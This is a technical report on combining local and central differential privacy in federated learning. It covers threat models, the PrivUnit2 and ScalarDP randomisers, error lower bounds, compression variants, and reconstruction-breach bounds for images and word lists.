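# Combining local and central differential privacy in federated learning

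## Federated learning, its two kinds of observer, and the two kinds of differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people or organisations hold separately. Each participant, or client, keeps its own records, uses them to compute a change to the shared model, and sends only that change to a coordinating server. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Google has since used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android phones, and Apple for speech recognition in Siri. Other groups have built systems for hospitals that hold medical records and for banks that want to detect fraud together.

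The model updates that clients send still contain information about their data, and the finished model can too. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. An operator can apply this limit on each device before it sends anything, at the server where the updates are combined, or in both places. The choice determines whom people must trust and how much data the training needs.

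### One round of training

The basic procedure comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The server holds the current model, which is a list θ of d numbers, its parameters. Training then repeats the same round many times:

1. The server picks a group of clients, the cohort. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection.
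2. The cohort downloads θ and a training program.
3. Each client i trains the model on its own data, which moves the parameters to new values θᵢ. The difference, Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ, is the client's update.
4. The clients send their updates, and the server averages them, typically giving more weight to clients with more data.
5. The server adds the average to θ. The next cohort receives the result.

In the simplest version, a client takes one step of gradient descent. It computes the gradient, which lists how quickly the model's error changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps before reporting, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments.

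The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) reports that training on phones ("cross-device" learning) typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Between 100,000 and 10 million devices contribute to one model, so a given phone may take part only once. In "cross-silo" learning, the clients are organizations such as hospitals or banks, and there are perhaps 2 to 100 of them, which can join every round.

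### How an update exposes data

Keeping the raw data on the phone does not keep its content there. The plainest demonstration, which Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, use to motivate their work at Apple, needs only a linear model. Such a model describes a person by a vector x of features, multiplies each feature by a parameter, and predicts from the sum ⟨θ, x⟩. If y is the correct answer, the error has the form φ(⟨θ, x⟩, y), and the chain rule gives its gradient as

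∇ℓ(θ; x, y) = c · x,

where c is a single number. The gradient is the person's data, rescaled.

Suppose x = (1, 0, 3) and c = −0.2. The gradient is then (−0.2, 0, −0.6), and anyone who sees it can tell that the second feature is zero and the third is three times the first. Often they can recover the scale too. Many linear models include a constant feature equal to 1 to fit an offset, and the gradient's entry for that feature is c. Dividing the gradient by c gives x exactly.

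A gradient over many examples mixes several such vectors, which makes individual examples harder to recover but doesn't necessarily hide much. McMahan and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that if a model's features record which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user has typed. They judged the summed gradients of dense neural networks harder to attack, but not safe. They also noted that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and usually contains much less. This doesn't usefully limit the leak, because the information that remains may be sensitive.

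### Who sees what

A client's report is what it sends, which is the update itself in plain federated learning and the update after randomisation on the device in the private designs. Training produces four things that someone could observe.

| What is visible | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| One client's report | Insiders, such as employees with access to the server; a hacker who controls the server |
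| The exact sum of a round's reports | Insiders; the hacker |
| The noised model after each round | Insiders; the hacker; clients in the next cohort |
| The final model | All of these, and outsiders who obtain the released model |

The hacker sees what the insider sees and may also tamper with the training. Clients see a model only in the rounds they join. An operator may install the final model on hundreds of millions of phones, and an attacker who fully compromises one of them can read every parameter.

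Some systems limit what insiders can see. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that hides individual reports from insiders by letting the server learn only their sum. Google used it in its earlier system because, as Daly and colleagues explain, the server could otherwise read client uploads directly. In Google's newer system, which departs further from the 2016 method, phones upload encrypted training data that only approved programs inside sealed server hardware can decrypt.

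Bhowmick and colleagues narrow the observers to two, which this report calls the insider and the outsider. The insider is a "curious onlooker", such as an employee, who sees every report but starts out knowing little about the person behind it. The outsider is an external adversary who sees the shared model and may know a great deal about particular people. The layered design depends on the insider having more access but less prior knowledge than the outsider. An employee who looks up a former partner's report fits neither description, because they have an insider's access and already know the person well.

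Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026) still draw this distinction in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*. They define one guarantee towards a third party who sees only the aggregated updates and another towards an "honest but curious" server, which follows the protocol but inspects every client's privatised update. A single system can therefore have several privacy parameters, one for each observer.

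### The definition, central and local

Let M be an algorithm that uses randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The inequality also holds when the pair is swapped, so any output is almost as likely without that person's data as with it. A smaller ε means a tighter limit and stronger privacy.

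In the central form, D holds everyone's data and M is the whole training process, with the released models as its output. Whoever runs M, normally the server in federated learning, handles the contributions before noise is added.

The local form moves the randomness to the client. Now M takes one client's data x and produces that client's report, and the condition is

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S)

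for all possible inputs x and x′. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, stress that the local definition involves no neighbouring datasets: any two inputs count, however unlike. This makes it far more demanding. A central mechanism has to hide one person's effect on a total that thousands of people share. A local mechanism has to make the reports of two completely different people hard to tell apart.

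Survey researchers were using a local mechanism, randomised response, in 1965, decades before differential privacy was defined. A respondent facing an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails lets a second coin choose the answer. The respondent therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = log 3, or about 1.1 (Cyffers, 2025, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*).

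### What a value of epsilon means

Epsilon has a concrete reading as a limit on guessing. Suppose an observer already knows that a client's data is either x or x′, sees the report, and must decide which. Let α be the rate of false alarms (deciding x′ when the truth is x) and π the rate of detections (deciding x′ when it is x′). Any decision rule amounts to a set S of reports that lead the observer to say x′. Applying the definition to S and to its complement yields the two bounds that Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, take as their starting point:

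π ≤ e^ε · α and π ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − α).

If the observer balances the two kinds of mistake, so that each happens with probability p, then π = 1 − p and α = p. The first bound becomes 1 − p ≤ e^ε · p, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Lowest possible error, both kinds equal | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 99.996% |

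At ε = 0, the observer can only guess at random. At ε = 1, the report helps somewhat. By ε = 5, the definition allows near-certain identification, and *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) concludes from the same calculation that differential privacy cannot give strong guarantees at such values.

That conclusion applies to an observer who has narrowed the possibilities to two. Cyffers gives an example with 3,790 possible emoji, where randomised response returns the true one 75% of the time and ε is about 9.3. The two-candidate bound alone would allow an error rate below one in ten thousand, but an observer who has no idea which emoji to expect and assumes the report is true will be wrong a quarter of the time. A large ε can therefore leave an observer uncertain if they started out uncertain, but it gives much less protection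 against one who already had a good idea of the answer.

### Delta, repetition and the unit of protection

Most central guarantees come with a second parameter, δ, which loosens the definition to

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

δ is usually needed because the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). The ratio of probabilities under two shifted bell curves grows without limit far out in the tails, so no finite ε is enough alone, and δ accounts for those rare outcomes. The testing view still applies, and *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) treats the general case, in which the lower bound on the balanced error becomes (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

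Even a small δ can still expose people's records. An algorithm that publishes each person's full record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0. If there are n people and δ = 1/n, it exposes one of them on average. Fu and colleagues therefore set δ below one over the size of the dataset. Most local mechanisms don't use δ.

Federated training releases information every round, and the privacy losses accumulate. Under basic composition, the epsilons and the deltas each add up. A client that sends ten reports, each with a local epsilon of 5, has a guarantee with a total epsilon of only 50 against an insider who keeps them all. The rule still holds when each step depends on earlier outputs, as in federated training, where every update starts from the previous round's model.

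Adding up each round's ε and δ gives a valid bound on the total privacy loss, but the bound is loose over thousands of noisy rounds. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) measures the loss with a different parameter, ρ, which can also be summed across rounds but gives a tighter bound for Gaussian noise. If one person can change a sum by at most s, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then ρ = s²/(2σ²). Operators often add up ρ over all of training and convert the total to a pair (ε, δ) for publication.

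That conversion can lose a lot of information. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which by itself barely restricts an attacker. Terada and colleagues used the underlying zCDP guarantee to calculate the pure ε (δ = 0) that would limit an attacker equally. It was 4.25 at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 2.94 at 5%. Published values of ε are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each was computed.

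Another property, post-processing, benefits the client. Computation on a differentially private output cannot weaken its guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The local epsilon therefore still holds if an insider runs any reconstruction software on a report. Similarly, a final model that the server derives from the noised models of earlier rounds adds no privacy loss beyond that of those models.

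The definitions also leave open what counts as one person's data. Record-level privacy hides a single training example, such as one of the thousands of sentences a person has typed, so a phrase they use daily could still be revealed. User-level privacy treats two datasets as neighbours when they differ by everything one client holds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* adopts this stronger version for phones, and a local mechanism that takes a phone's whole dataset as its input also protects everything that client holds. The choice is less obvious for hospitals, because the patients are the ones who need protection, and hiding an entire hospital's contribution takes a lot of noise when there are only a few dozen hospitals. Auddy and colleagues define both of their guarantees for a single record.

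### The dilemma

Central differential privacy gives good accuracy because the server adds noise once, to a sum over the whole cohort. It does not protect clients from people who can read their reports before the noise is added. Local differential privacy removes the need to trust those people, but every client must then add enough noise to disguise its own data completely.

Local privacy reduces the effective number of participants by an amount that is known quite precisely. For small ε, *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) showed that in many problems with d parameters this number falls from n to about n·ε²/d. *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity* (Duchi and Rogers, 2019) extended the result to all privacy levels, showing that the effective number is n·min(ε, ε², d)/d, up to constant factors. Local privacy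 therefore multiplies the data needed by about d/min(ε, ε²) for any ε up to d. The proof treats privacy as a limit on communication. A report with local ε above 1 can convey only about ε bits about the client's data, while estimating d unrelated quantities takes roughly d bits from each client.

For a model with a million parameters, ten million phones at ε = 1 are equivalent to about ten phones without privacy, and at ε = 100 to about a thousand. These are worst-case figures for parameters that vary independently, and Duchi and Rogers note that correlations can allow faster learning. Still, organisations that have made strict local privacy work have mostly used it for simpler tasks, such as counting popular items, and with enormous numbers of reports. Snap's spam classifier, for example, used up to a billion.

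Bhowmick and colleagues proposed in 2018 to give each observer a separate guarantee. Each device randomises its update with a local epsilon far above 1. This is too weak to stop an observer from telling two candidate inputs apart, but it makes it hard for an insider who knows little about the person to reconstruct their data. The server then limits the size of each report and adds noise to the sum, so the released models have a much stronger central guarantee against outsiders.

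## Randomising an update on the device

In the 2018 design, a phone replaces its update with a random vector before sending anything. The vector is correct on average, meaning that if the phone randomised the same update many times, the mean of the results would approach that update. Any single report can be far off, but the errors of different clients point in unrelated directions, so they largely cancel when the server adds up a cohort's reports, whereas a systematic error would remain in the sum.

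Bhowmick and colleagues split the update Δ into its length, r = ‖Δ‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and its direction, u = Δ/r, a vector of length 1. PrivUnit2 randomises the direction, ScalarDP randomises the length, and the client sends the product of the two results. This keeps the noise in proportion to the update, because most of the noise comes from randomising the direction, and multiplying by a small length shrinks it. A mechanism that adds noise to the whole vector must add enough to hide the largest update any client could have, even when a client's own update is tiny.

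### The direction: PrivUnit2

The unit vectors in d dimensions form the surface of a sphere. The inner product ⟨v, u⟩ of two unit vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. PrivUnit2 takes the true direction u and two settings, a threshold γ between 0 and 1 and a probability p of at least 1/2:

1. With probability p, the client draws V uniformly at random from the cap around u, which contains every unit vector v with ⟨v, u⟩ ≥ γ.
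2. Otherwise, it draws V uniformly from the rest of the sphere.
3. It outputs Z = V/m, where m is the average value of ⟨V, u⟩.

The last step makes the result correct on average. Both regions are symmetrical around u, so the sideways parts of V average to zero and the mean of V is m·u. If γ₊ is the average inner product inside the cap and γ₋ is the average outside it, which is slightly negative, then m = p·γ₊ + (1 − p)·γ₋. Written out, this is

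m = (1 − γ²)^α / (2^(d−2) · (d − 1)) · [ p/(B(α, α) − B(τ; α, α)) − (1 − p)/B(τ; α, α) ],

with α = (d − 1)/2 and τ = (1 + γ)/2. B(α, α) and B(τ; α, α) are the complete and incomplete beta functions, standard integrals that here measure slices of the sphere.

To find the privacy level, let C be the fraction of the sphere that the cap covers. The probability density of V is proportional to p/C inside the cap and to (1 − p)/(1 − C) outside. A report helps an observer most when it lies inside the cap of one candidate direction and outside the cap of the other. It is then more probable under the first candidate by the factor

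p/(1 − p) · (1 − C)/C,

and the direction's epsilon, ε₁, is the logarithm of this factor. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so ε₁ has two parts. The part log(p/(1 − p)) pays for drawing from the cap more often. The part log((1 − C)/C) pays for a narrower cap, and it grows with γ.

An earlier mechanism by Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright used half the sphere as its cap, which corresponds to γ = 0. This works well for ε up to about 1. For larger ε, the mechanism can only raise p, and even p = 1 just ensures that V lies in the correct half. In high dimensions, nearly all points on a half-sphere are almost at right angles to u, so the average inner product is only about √(2/(πd)). For a model with 3.27 million parameters, a client would have to stretch V to a length of about 2,270, however large ε was. PrivUnit2 avoids this limit by raising γ along with ε.

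### The length: ScalarDP

ScalarDP extends the coin-flipping survey from two possible answers to k + 1. It needs a maximum length r_max, fixed in advance, and treats any longer update as having length r_max. With ε now standing for the length's own privacy parameter, the steps are:

1. The client divides the range from 0 to r_max into k equal steps and rounds r up or down to a neighbouring grid point. It chooses at random, with probabilities that make the rounded value correct on average. Call the grid point's index J.
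2. With probability e^ε/(e^ε + k), the client keeps J. Otherwise it picks one of the other k indices uniformly.
3. It converts the resulting index Ĵ into the length a·(Ĵ − b), where a = (e^ε + k)/(e^ε − 1) · r_max/k and b = k(k + 1)/(2(e^ε + k)).

Random replacement pulls the average towards the middle of the range, and the constants a and b undo that pull.

Bhowmick and colleagues used ε = 10, r_max = 5 and k = 29 in one experiment. An update of length 1 sits 5.8 steps along the grid, so the client rounds it up to 6 with probability 80% and down to 5 with probability 20%. It keeps that index 99.87% of the time. The reported length is usually 1.03 or 0.86, with a typical error of about 0.1.

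Increasing k makes the grid finer, so the squared rounding error falls in proportion to 1/k². It also adds wrong values that random replacement can report, so the squared error from replacement grows in proportion to k/e^ε. The two errors balance when k is about e^(ε/3). The total squared error is then of order r_max² · e^(−2ε/3), which is the best possible order. A variant of the algorithm uses finer grid steps near zero to report small lengths more accurately.

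### How the epsilons add

Bhowmick and colleagues call a pair of mechanisms (ε₁, ε₂)-separated differentially private if one is ε₁-locally private for the direction and the other is ε₂-locally private for the length. The client randomises the direction and length independently, so the probability of any pair of outputs is the product of their probabilities. Changing the update can multiply this product by at most e^(ε₁) · e^(ε₂), so the local epsilon of the whole report is ε₁ + ε₂.

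In the neural network experiments, ε₂ was always 10, while ε₁ ranged from 50 to 10,000. The team allocated 99% of ε₁ to the cap and 1% to p. At ε₁ = 500, for example, a report has a local epsilon of 495 + 5 + 10 = 510. A value this large is meant to protect only against insiders who initially know little about the client.

### A report in numbers

One experiment trained a network with d = 3,274,634 parameters to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. Each round used 200 simulated clients with 100 images each. The table applies PrivUnit2 to an update of length 1 and leaves out the small error from ScalarDP. The paper doesn't report the values in the last three columns, which are calculated from the published parameters.

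| Direction epsilon ε₁ | γ | p | Length of one report | Length of error, average of 200 reports | Length of error, average of 10,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01729 | 0.993 | 58 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| 250 | 0.01217 | 0.924 | 89 | 6.3 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.00760 | 0.731 | 179 | 13 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.00526 | 0.622 | 302 | 21 | 3.0 |

At ε₁ = 500, the cap contains fewer than one in 10²¹⁴ of all directions. A random direction typically has an inner product with u of about 1/√d, or 0.00055 in size, and the cap starts 31 times further out, at 0.0173. Even so, a vector at the edge of the cap is 89 degrees away from u. The client must scale it by roughly 1/γ to make its component along u equal 1 on average. The resulting report has a length of 58, nearly all of it noise perpendicular to u.

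Averaging n reports divides the length of the error by √n. With 200 reports, the error still has length 4.1, while the signal has length 1 if all 200 clients have the same update and is shorter if their updates differ. Reducing the error to length 1 takes about 3,400 reports. In the central layer, long reports also require either a larger clip bound, and so more noise, or heavier clipping.

### Why the error cannot shrink faster

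For ε between 1 and d, the expected squared error of a PrivUnit2 report is of order d/ε. A geometric argument shows why. A cap with threshold γ covers roughly e^(−dγ²/2) of the sphere, so if clients' true directions were spread evenly and the mechanism treated all directions alike, about that fraction of reports would land in the cap. Under local privacy, the probability for a client whose true direction is at the cap's centre can be at most e^ε times higher. Its reports can therefore land there reliably only if dγ²/2 is no larger than about ε, which limits γ to about √(2ε/d). Stretching such a vector by 1/γ gives a squared length of about d/(2ε). For the MNIST network at ε = 500, the corresponding length is 57, and PrivUnit2's reports have length 58.

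Bhowmick and colleagues use Duchi and Rogers' result on the effective number of participants to show that any mechanism that is correct on average and has ε ≤ d must have an expected squared error of at least c·d/min(ε, ε²), for some constant c. If single reports could have a smaller error, averaging n of them would estimate a mean more accurately than Duchi and Rogers proved possible. The bound also applies to mechanisms with a failure probability δ of up to 1/2, so allowing failures doesn't improve the order of the error. A biased mechanism can have a smaller error on one report. Always sending zero, for instance, gives a squared error of 1, but averaging many reports doesn't reduce it.

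Adding noise directly to u satisfies the same kind of definition but distorts the update more. The lengths below are again calculated for the MNIST network at ε = 500.

| Method | Order of squared error | Length of error |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially with its length | d²/ε² | about 13,000 |
| Half-sphere sampling (γ = 0) | d/min(1, ε²) | about 2,270 |
| Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁹ | d·log(1/δ)/ε² for small ε | about 140 |
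| PrivUnit2 | d/ε | 58 |

The textbook formula for Gaussian noise holds for ε below 1. At the larger ε used here, it would give an error of length 47, making Gaussian noise seem more accurate than PrivUnit2, but noise that small would not meet the stated guarantee. The figure of 140 comes from the zCDP formula and a standard conversion to ε and δ, with s = 2 because two unit vectors can be up to 2 apart. Gaussian noise also lets the guarantee fail for rare reports, while PrivUnit2 limits what every possible report can reveal.

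### The best constants

Mechanisms with the same order of error can still differ in error by a factor of two or three, which matters when recruiting more clients is expensive or impossible. *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (Asi, Feldman and Talwar, 2022) proves that PrivUnit2 with the best γ and p has the smallest worst-case squared error of any protocol that is correct on average, satisfies pure ε-local privacy and takes one report from each client.

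Their proof also explains the shape of the mechanism. It first shows that the server can do no better than average the reports. Rotating an input at random, and rotating the output back, makes the error equal for all directions, and giving every report the same length adds essentially no error. The remaining problem is to choose a probability density on the sphere that is weighted as far as possible towards u, while its highest and lowest values differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The best density takes one of these two extreme values almost everywhere, with the higher value on the cap of directions closest to u.

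The 2018 experiments did not use the best settings. At ε₁ = 50, they allocated only 0.5 to p, so 38% of reports came from outside the cap and carried almost no information. Allocating 5 to p and 45 to the cap would shorten a report from 302 to about 197, by the same arithmetic as before, and cut the squared error by more than half. Implementers should take m from the 2018 paper, because the version that Asi and colleagues print has a plus sign instead of a minus. With γ = 0 and p = 1/2, V is uniform over the whole sphere, so m must be zero, and only the formula with the minus sign gives zero.

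The best γ and p for PrivUnit2 depend on d and are awkward to calculate. The 2022 paper therefore introduces PrivUnitG, which draws the component of V along u from a Gaussian restricted to values above or below a threshold, and fills the other directions with Gaussian noise. Its error approaches that of PrivUnit2 as d grows, and its best settings do not depend on d. Despite the Gaussian draws, PrivUnitG satisfies pure differential privacy. A report's density is always the same Gaussian density multiplied by one of two constants, so the ratio between two inputs stays bounded even in the tails.

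These optimality results concern a single report that the observer can link to its sender, and they do not carry over to systems where an intermediary shuffles the reports to hide who sent them. *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation* (2026) proves that, with shuffling, the leading constant in PrivUnit's error is at least π/2 in high dimensions, so it cannot approach 1.

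### Smaller reports

A PrivUnit2 report is as large as the update itself. For the MNIST network, it contains 3.27 million numbers, or 13 megabytes at 32 bits each. *Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a client can send far less with almost no loss of accuracy. In its method, ProjUnit, each client projects its direction onto a random space of k dimensions, rescales the result to length 1 and applies PrivUnitG to it. The client then sends k numbers and a short seed that the server uses to reconstruct the projection.

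Projection adds a squared error of order d/k. The privacy noise is already of order d/ε, so projection adds little to the total error if k is much larger than ε. In tests with d = 32,768, 50 clients and ε = 10 or 16, k = 1,000 was enough to match PrivUnitG. For a model with a million parameters, the authors estimate that the report would take 4 to 8 kilobytes, compared with 4 megabytes for the full vector. The 2018 setting of ε = 500 would require a k in the tens of thousands, still a small fraction of 3.27 million.

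Rescaling the projected vector introduces a slight bias that adding more clients does not remove. The bias is negligible when d is large compared with the number of clients, and the paper includes a nearly unbiased version for other cases. A faster variant, FastProjUnit, uses a structured projection that a phone can compute in about d·log d steps. An earlier way of compressing PrivUnitG needed about e^ε·d steps, or about 160,000·d at ε = 12. In another variant, all clients share part of the projection, so the server can reverse that part once for the whole sum.

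*sqSGD* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) instead reduces the number of bits per coordinate. It starts from PrivUnit∞, a version of the 2018 mechanism for updates with bounded coordinates. The client randomly rounds each coordinate to one of K evenly spaced levels. With probability p, it then picks a random vector that agrees with the rounded one in more than a set number of coordinates, and otherwise it picks one that does not. With K = 2, this is PrivUnit∞. A report takes d·log₂K bits, or about 1.6 megabytes for the MNIST network with 16 levels.

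The full method adds two steps that reduce the error. Each client reports only a random subset of its coordinates, which saves bits and divides the same ε among fewer numbers. The client also applies a random rotation before rounding, which evens out the sizes of the coordinates and reduces the rounding error. The method guarantees pure differential privacy, as do ProjUnit and its variants.

### Different clients, and protection for labels only

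*High-Probability Bounds For Heterogeneous Local Differential Privacy* (2025) keeps the pure guarantee but gives each client its own ε, building on the earlier mechanism of Duchi and colleagues. Its main result is a bound on the estimate's error that may fail with probability β. The bound grows with d + log(1/β), whereas standard inequalities would give d·log(1/β). At d = 1,000 and β = 0.1%, that is about 1,007 compared with 6,900, ignoring constants.

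*Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy* (2026) protects only the label of each example, such as the diagnosis attached to a scan, and treats everything else as public. If there are K possible labels (10 for handwritten digits), an example can produce only K different gradients. The client can then randomise its gradient within the K-dimensional space they span, so the error depends on K rather than d. This greatly reduces the error where only the label is private, but it wouldn't suit a keyboard model, because everything the user types is private.

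### Randomisers that allow a failure probability

Other recent methods accept a δ, and some also hide less than a client's whole update. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (Behnia, Birrell and colleagues, 2025) presents L-RDP, in which each client limits the size of every example's gradient, averages over a small batch and adds Gaussian noise. L-RDP tracks each client's privacy loss over the rounds it joins, using Rényi differential privacy, a close relative of zCDP that converts to ε and δ. It also fixes the batch size. Standard methods let this vary at random, and in one example from the paper their memory use ranges from 7 to 21 gigabytes, enough to force smaller institutions out of training.

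The L-RDP guarantee holds even if the server misbehaves, as long as the server has no other access to the client's data. However, the guarantee is record-level, which suits hospitals better than phones. PrivUnit2 instead hides the whole update.

*Locally Private Inference for Riemannian Stochastic Optimization* (2026) covers models whose parameters must lie on a curved surface. Each user randomises a gradient in the flat space that touches the surface at the current model, then sends one message. Privacy losses do not accumulate because no user takes part again. The privacy definition compares any two possible inputs, as local privacy normally does, but includes a δ.

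*Differentially Private Distributed Optimization via the Intrinsic Randomness of Zeroth-Order Estimators* (2026) relies on a randomly chosen direction for privacy instead of adding separate noise. Each participant measures how steeply its error changes along that direction and reports the direction scaled by the slope. For two possible gradients g and g′, the privacy loss from a report y depends on the ratio ⟨g′, y⟩/⟨g, y⟩, which can grow without limit as y approaches a right angle to g. The paper bounds the probability of such reports, and that bound becomes the δ of each round. The proof also assumes that g and g′ differ by less than 2·tanh(ε/d) on the paper's measure of distance. At ε = 1 and d = 1,000, this limit is only 0.002, so the guarantee covers only pairs of gradients that are very close on this measure, not any two possible updates.

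*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of Gaussian noise for each layer of a neural network. A client adds more noise to a layer whose weights closely resemble those of the shared model, on the theory that such a layer exposes more. It adds none to layers with small weights, which the authors consider unimportant for prediction and hard to exploit. They report 46% less noise on average than five earlier methods.

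Part of that saving comes from leaving layers unprotected. A layer with small weights can still have an informative update, and anyone who knows the model the client started from can subtract it to recover that update exactly. Li and colleagues assume a fully trusted server and defend only against curious clients, so their method doesn't provide the protection from the server that local differential privacy is meant to give. The formal guarantee is also weak. It applies to one round, with δ = 0.02. Each client joins about 40 of the 400 rounds in their experiments, so the deltas add up to 0.8 under basic composition.

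## What the local layer guarantees against insiders

By the usual reading of differential privacy, a local epsilon of 510 gives almost no protection. If an insider has narrowed a person's data to two possibilities, the definition allows them to pick the wrong one less than once in 10²²¹ attempts. Bhowmick and colleagues argue that an employee looking through reports from millions of phones rarely starts with two possibilities, and has to work out a stranger's data from the report alone. That can be hard even when epsilon is large, if the data has many dimensions.

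### What counts as a breach

Let X be a person's data, W the update that the phone computes from it, and Z the report. The insider wants to learn some feature of the data, f(X), such as a coarse version of a photograph or the list of words someone has typed. The prior π is a probability distribution that describes the insider's beliefs about X before seeing the report. A loss function L measures how far a guess is from f(X), and a tolerance α sets how close the guess must be to count as a success.

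A guessing rule v̂ turns each report z into a guess v̂(z). It achieves an (α, p, f)-reconstruction breach if, for at least one possible report z,

P(L(f(X), v̂(z)) ≤ α | Z = z) > p.

A mechanism protects f(X) at this level if no guessing rule achieves a breach. This must hold for every report a phone could send, however rare. PrivUnit2 and ScalarDP can meet this condition because they satisfy pure differential privacy, but Gaussian noise cannot.

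### Guessing blind and guessing with the report

The key lemma compares guessing after reading a report with guessing blind. Write q(z | x) for the probability density of report z when the data is x, and q(z) for its average over the prior. The proof has four steps:

1. Bayes' rule gives the insider's belief in x after seeing z: π(x | z) = π(x) · q(z | x)/q(z).
2. Local differential privacy requires q(z | x) ≤ e^ε · q(z | x′) for every possible x′. Averaging the right-hand side over the prior turns it into e^ε · q(z), so q(z | x) ≤ e^ε · q(z).
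3. Substituting this into the first step gives π(x | z) ≤ e^ε · π(x). No possibility can become more than e^ε times as likely as the insider already thought it.
4. After seeing z, the insider settles on the guess v̂(z). Adding up the last inequality over every x for which this guess is close enough shows that its chance of success is at most e^ε times what it would have been beforehand.

So if no fixed guess succeeds with probability above p₀, no rule for guessing from reports succeeds with probability above e^ε · p₀.

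At ε = 500, the factor e^ε is about 10²¹⁷, so the lemma helps only if a blind guess has less than about a 10⁻²¹⁷ chance of success. High-dimensional data can meet that condition. A blind guess at 1,000 fair coin flips is entirely right with probability 10⁻³⁰¹, and a report with ε = 500 raises this to at most about 10⁻⁸⁴. The lemma can stop helping if the insider accepts some errors. The chance of guessing at least 900 of the 1,000 flips right is about 10⁻¹⁶¹, and multiplying that by 10²¹⁷ gives a number far above 1, so the lemma doesn't limit the insider's chance of success.

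### The bound for images

Bhowmick and colleagues apply the lemma to an insider who wants a low-resolution version of an image or a similar summary. A matrix A with k orthonormal rows (of length 1 and at right angles to one another) extracts k features from the data x. The insider tries to recover their direction, f(x) = Ax/‖Ax‖. For k of at least 4, the probability that a guess is accurate enough is at most

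exp(ε + ρ₀ + (k/2) · log(1 − a²)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the local epsilon of the report.
- k is the number of dimensions the insider wants to recover.
- a, between 0 and 1/√2, is the accuracy that counts as success, measured as the inner product between the guess and the truth, both of length 1. A perfect guess scores 1 and a random one about 0. In terms of distance, the guess must lie within √(2 − 2a) of the truth.
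- ρ₀ measures prior knowledge. The insider's prior density is nowhere more than e^(ρ₀) times that of a uniform distribution, so ρ₀ = 0 means that every direction seems equally likely. It has no connection with the ρ of zCDP.

The last term comes from geometry. The probability that a uniformly random direction in k dimensions has an inner product above a with any fixed guess is at most (1 − a²)^(k/2). Prior knowledge can multiply this bound by e^(ρ₀), and applying the lemma adds a further factor of e^ε.

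With ε = 500, a = 0.7 and a uniform prior, the exponent is 500 − 0.337k, since log(1 − 0.49) is −0.673. It is negative only when k exceeds about 1,485. The bound then falls quickly, to 0.7% at k = 1,500 and below 10⁻¹⁶ at k = 1,600. Including the additional ε of 10 that the MNIST experiment used for the update's length raises the threshold to about 1,515.

A 32 by 32 pixel greyscale thumbnail has k = 1,024, so the bound does not cover it at this accuracy. A second version of the bound, for larger a, rules out only reconstructions that score above about 0.79. For a 64 by 64 pixel image, it rules out reconstructions that score above about 0.46.

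At the same ε₁, an insider could learn much more from a report on a small model than from one on a network with 3.27 million parameters. Suppose a linear model has one parameter per pixel and a phone trains it on a single thumbnail. The update is then a rescaled copy of the thumbnail. With d = 1,024 and ε₁ = 500, the cap from which PrivUnit2 draws starts at γ ≈ 0.78, so about 99% of reports would have an inner product of at least 0.78 with the image's direction.

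### The bound for word lists

Text is far from uniform, because some words appear in almost everyone's messages. For text, Bhowmick and colleagues represent each user by a list with an entry for each of the d words in a dictionary. The entry is 1 if the user has typed the word and 0 otherwise. They assume a Zipfian prior, in which the user has typed the j-th most common word with probability min(m/j, 1), independently of the other words. A phone may take part only if its user has typed at least m different words.

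The insider guesses a set of words. Precision is the share of guessed words that the user really typed, and recall is the share of the user's words that the insider guessed. A reconstruction succeeds if both reach chosen levels. The probability that a blind guess succeeds shrinks exponentially in m. Applying the lemma multiplies that probability by e^ε, so these effects cancel when ε is a fixed fraction of m. The resulting advice is to require many items from each user and keep ε to a small multiple of m.

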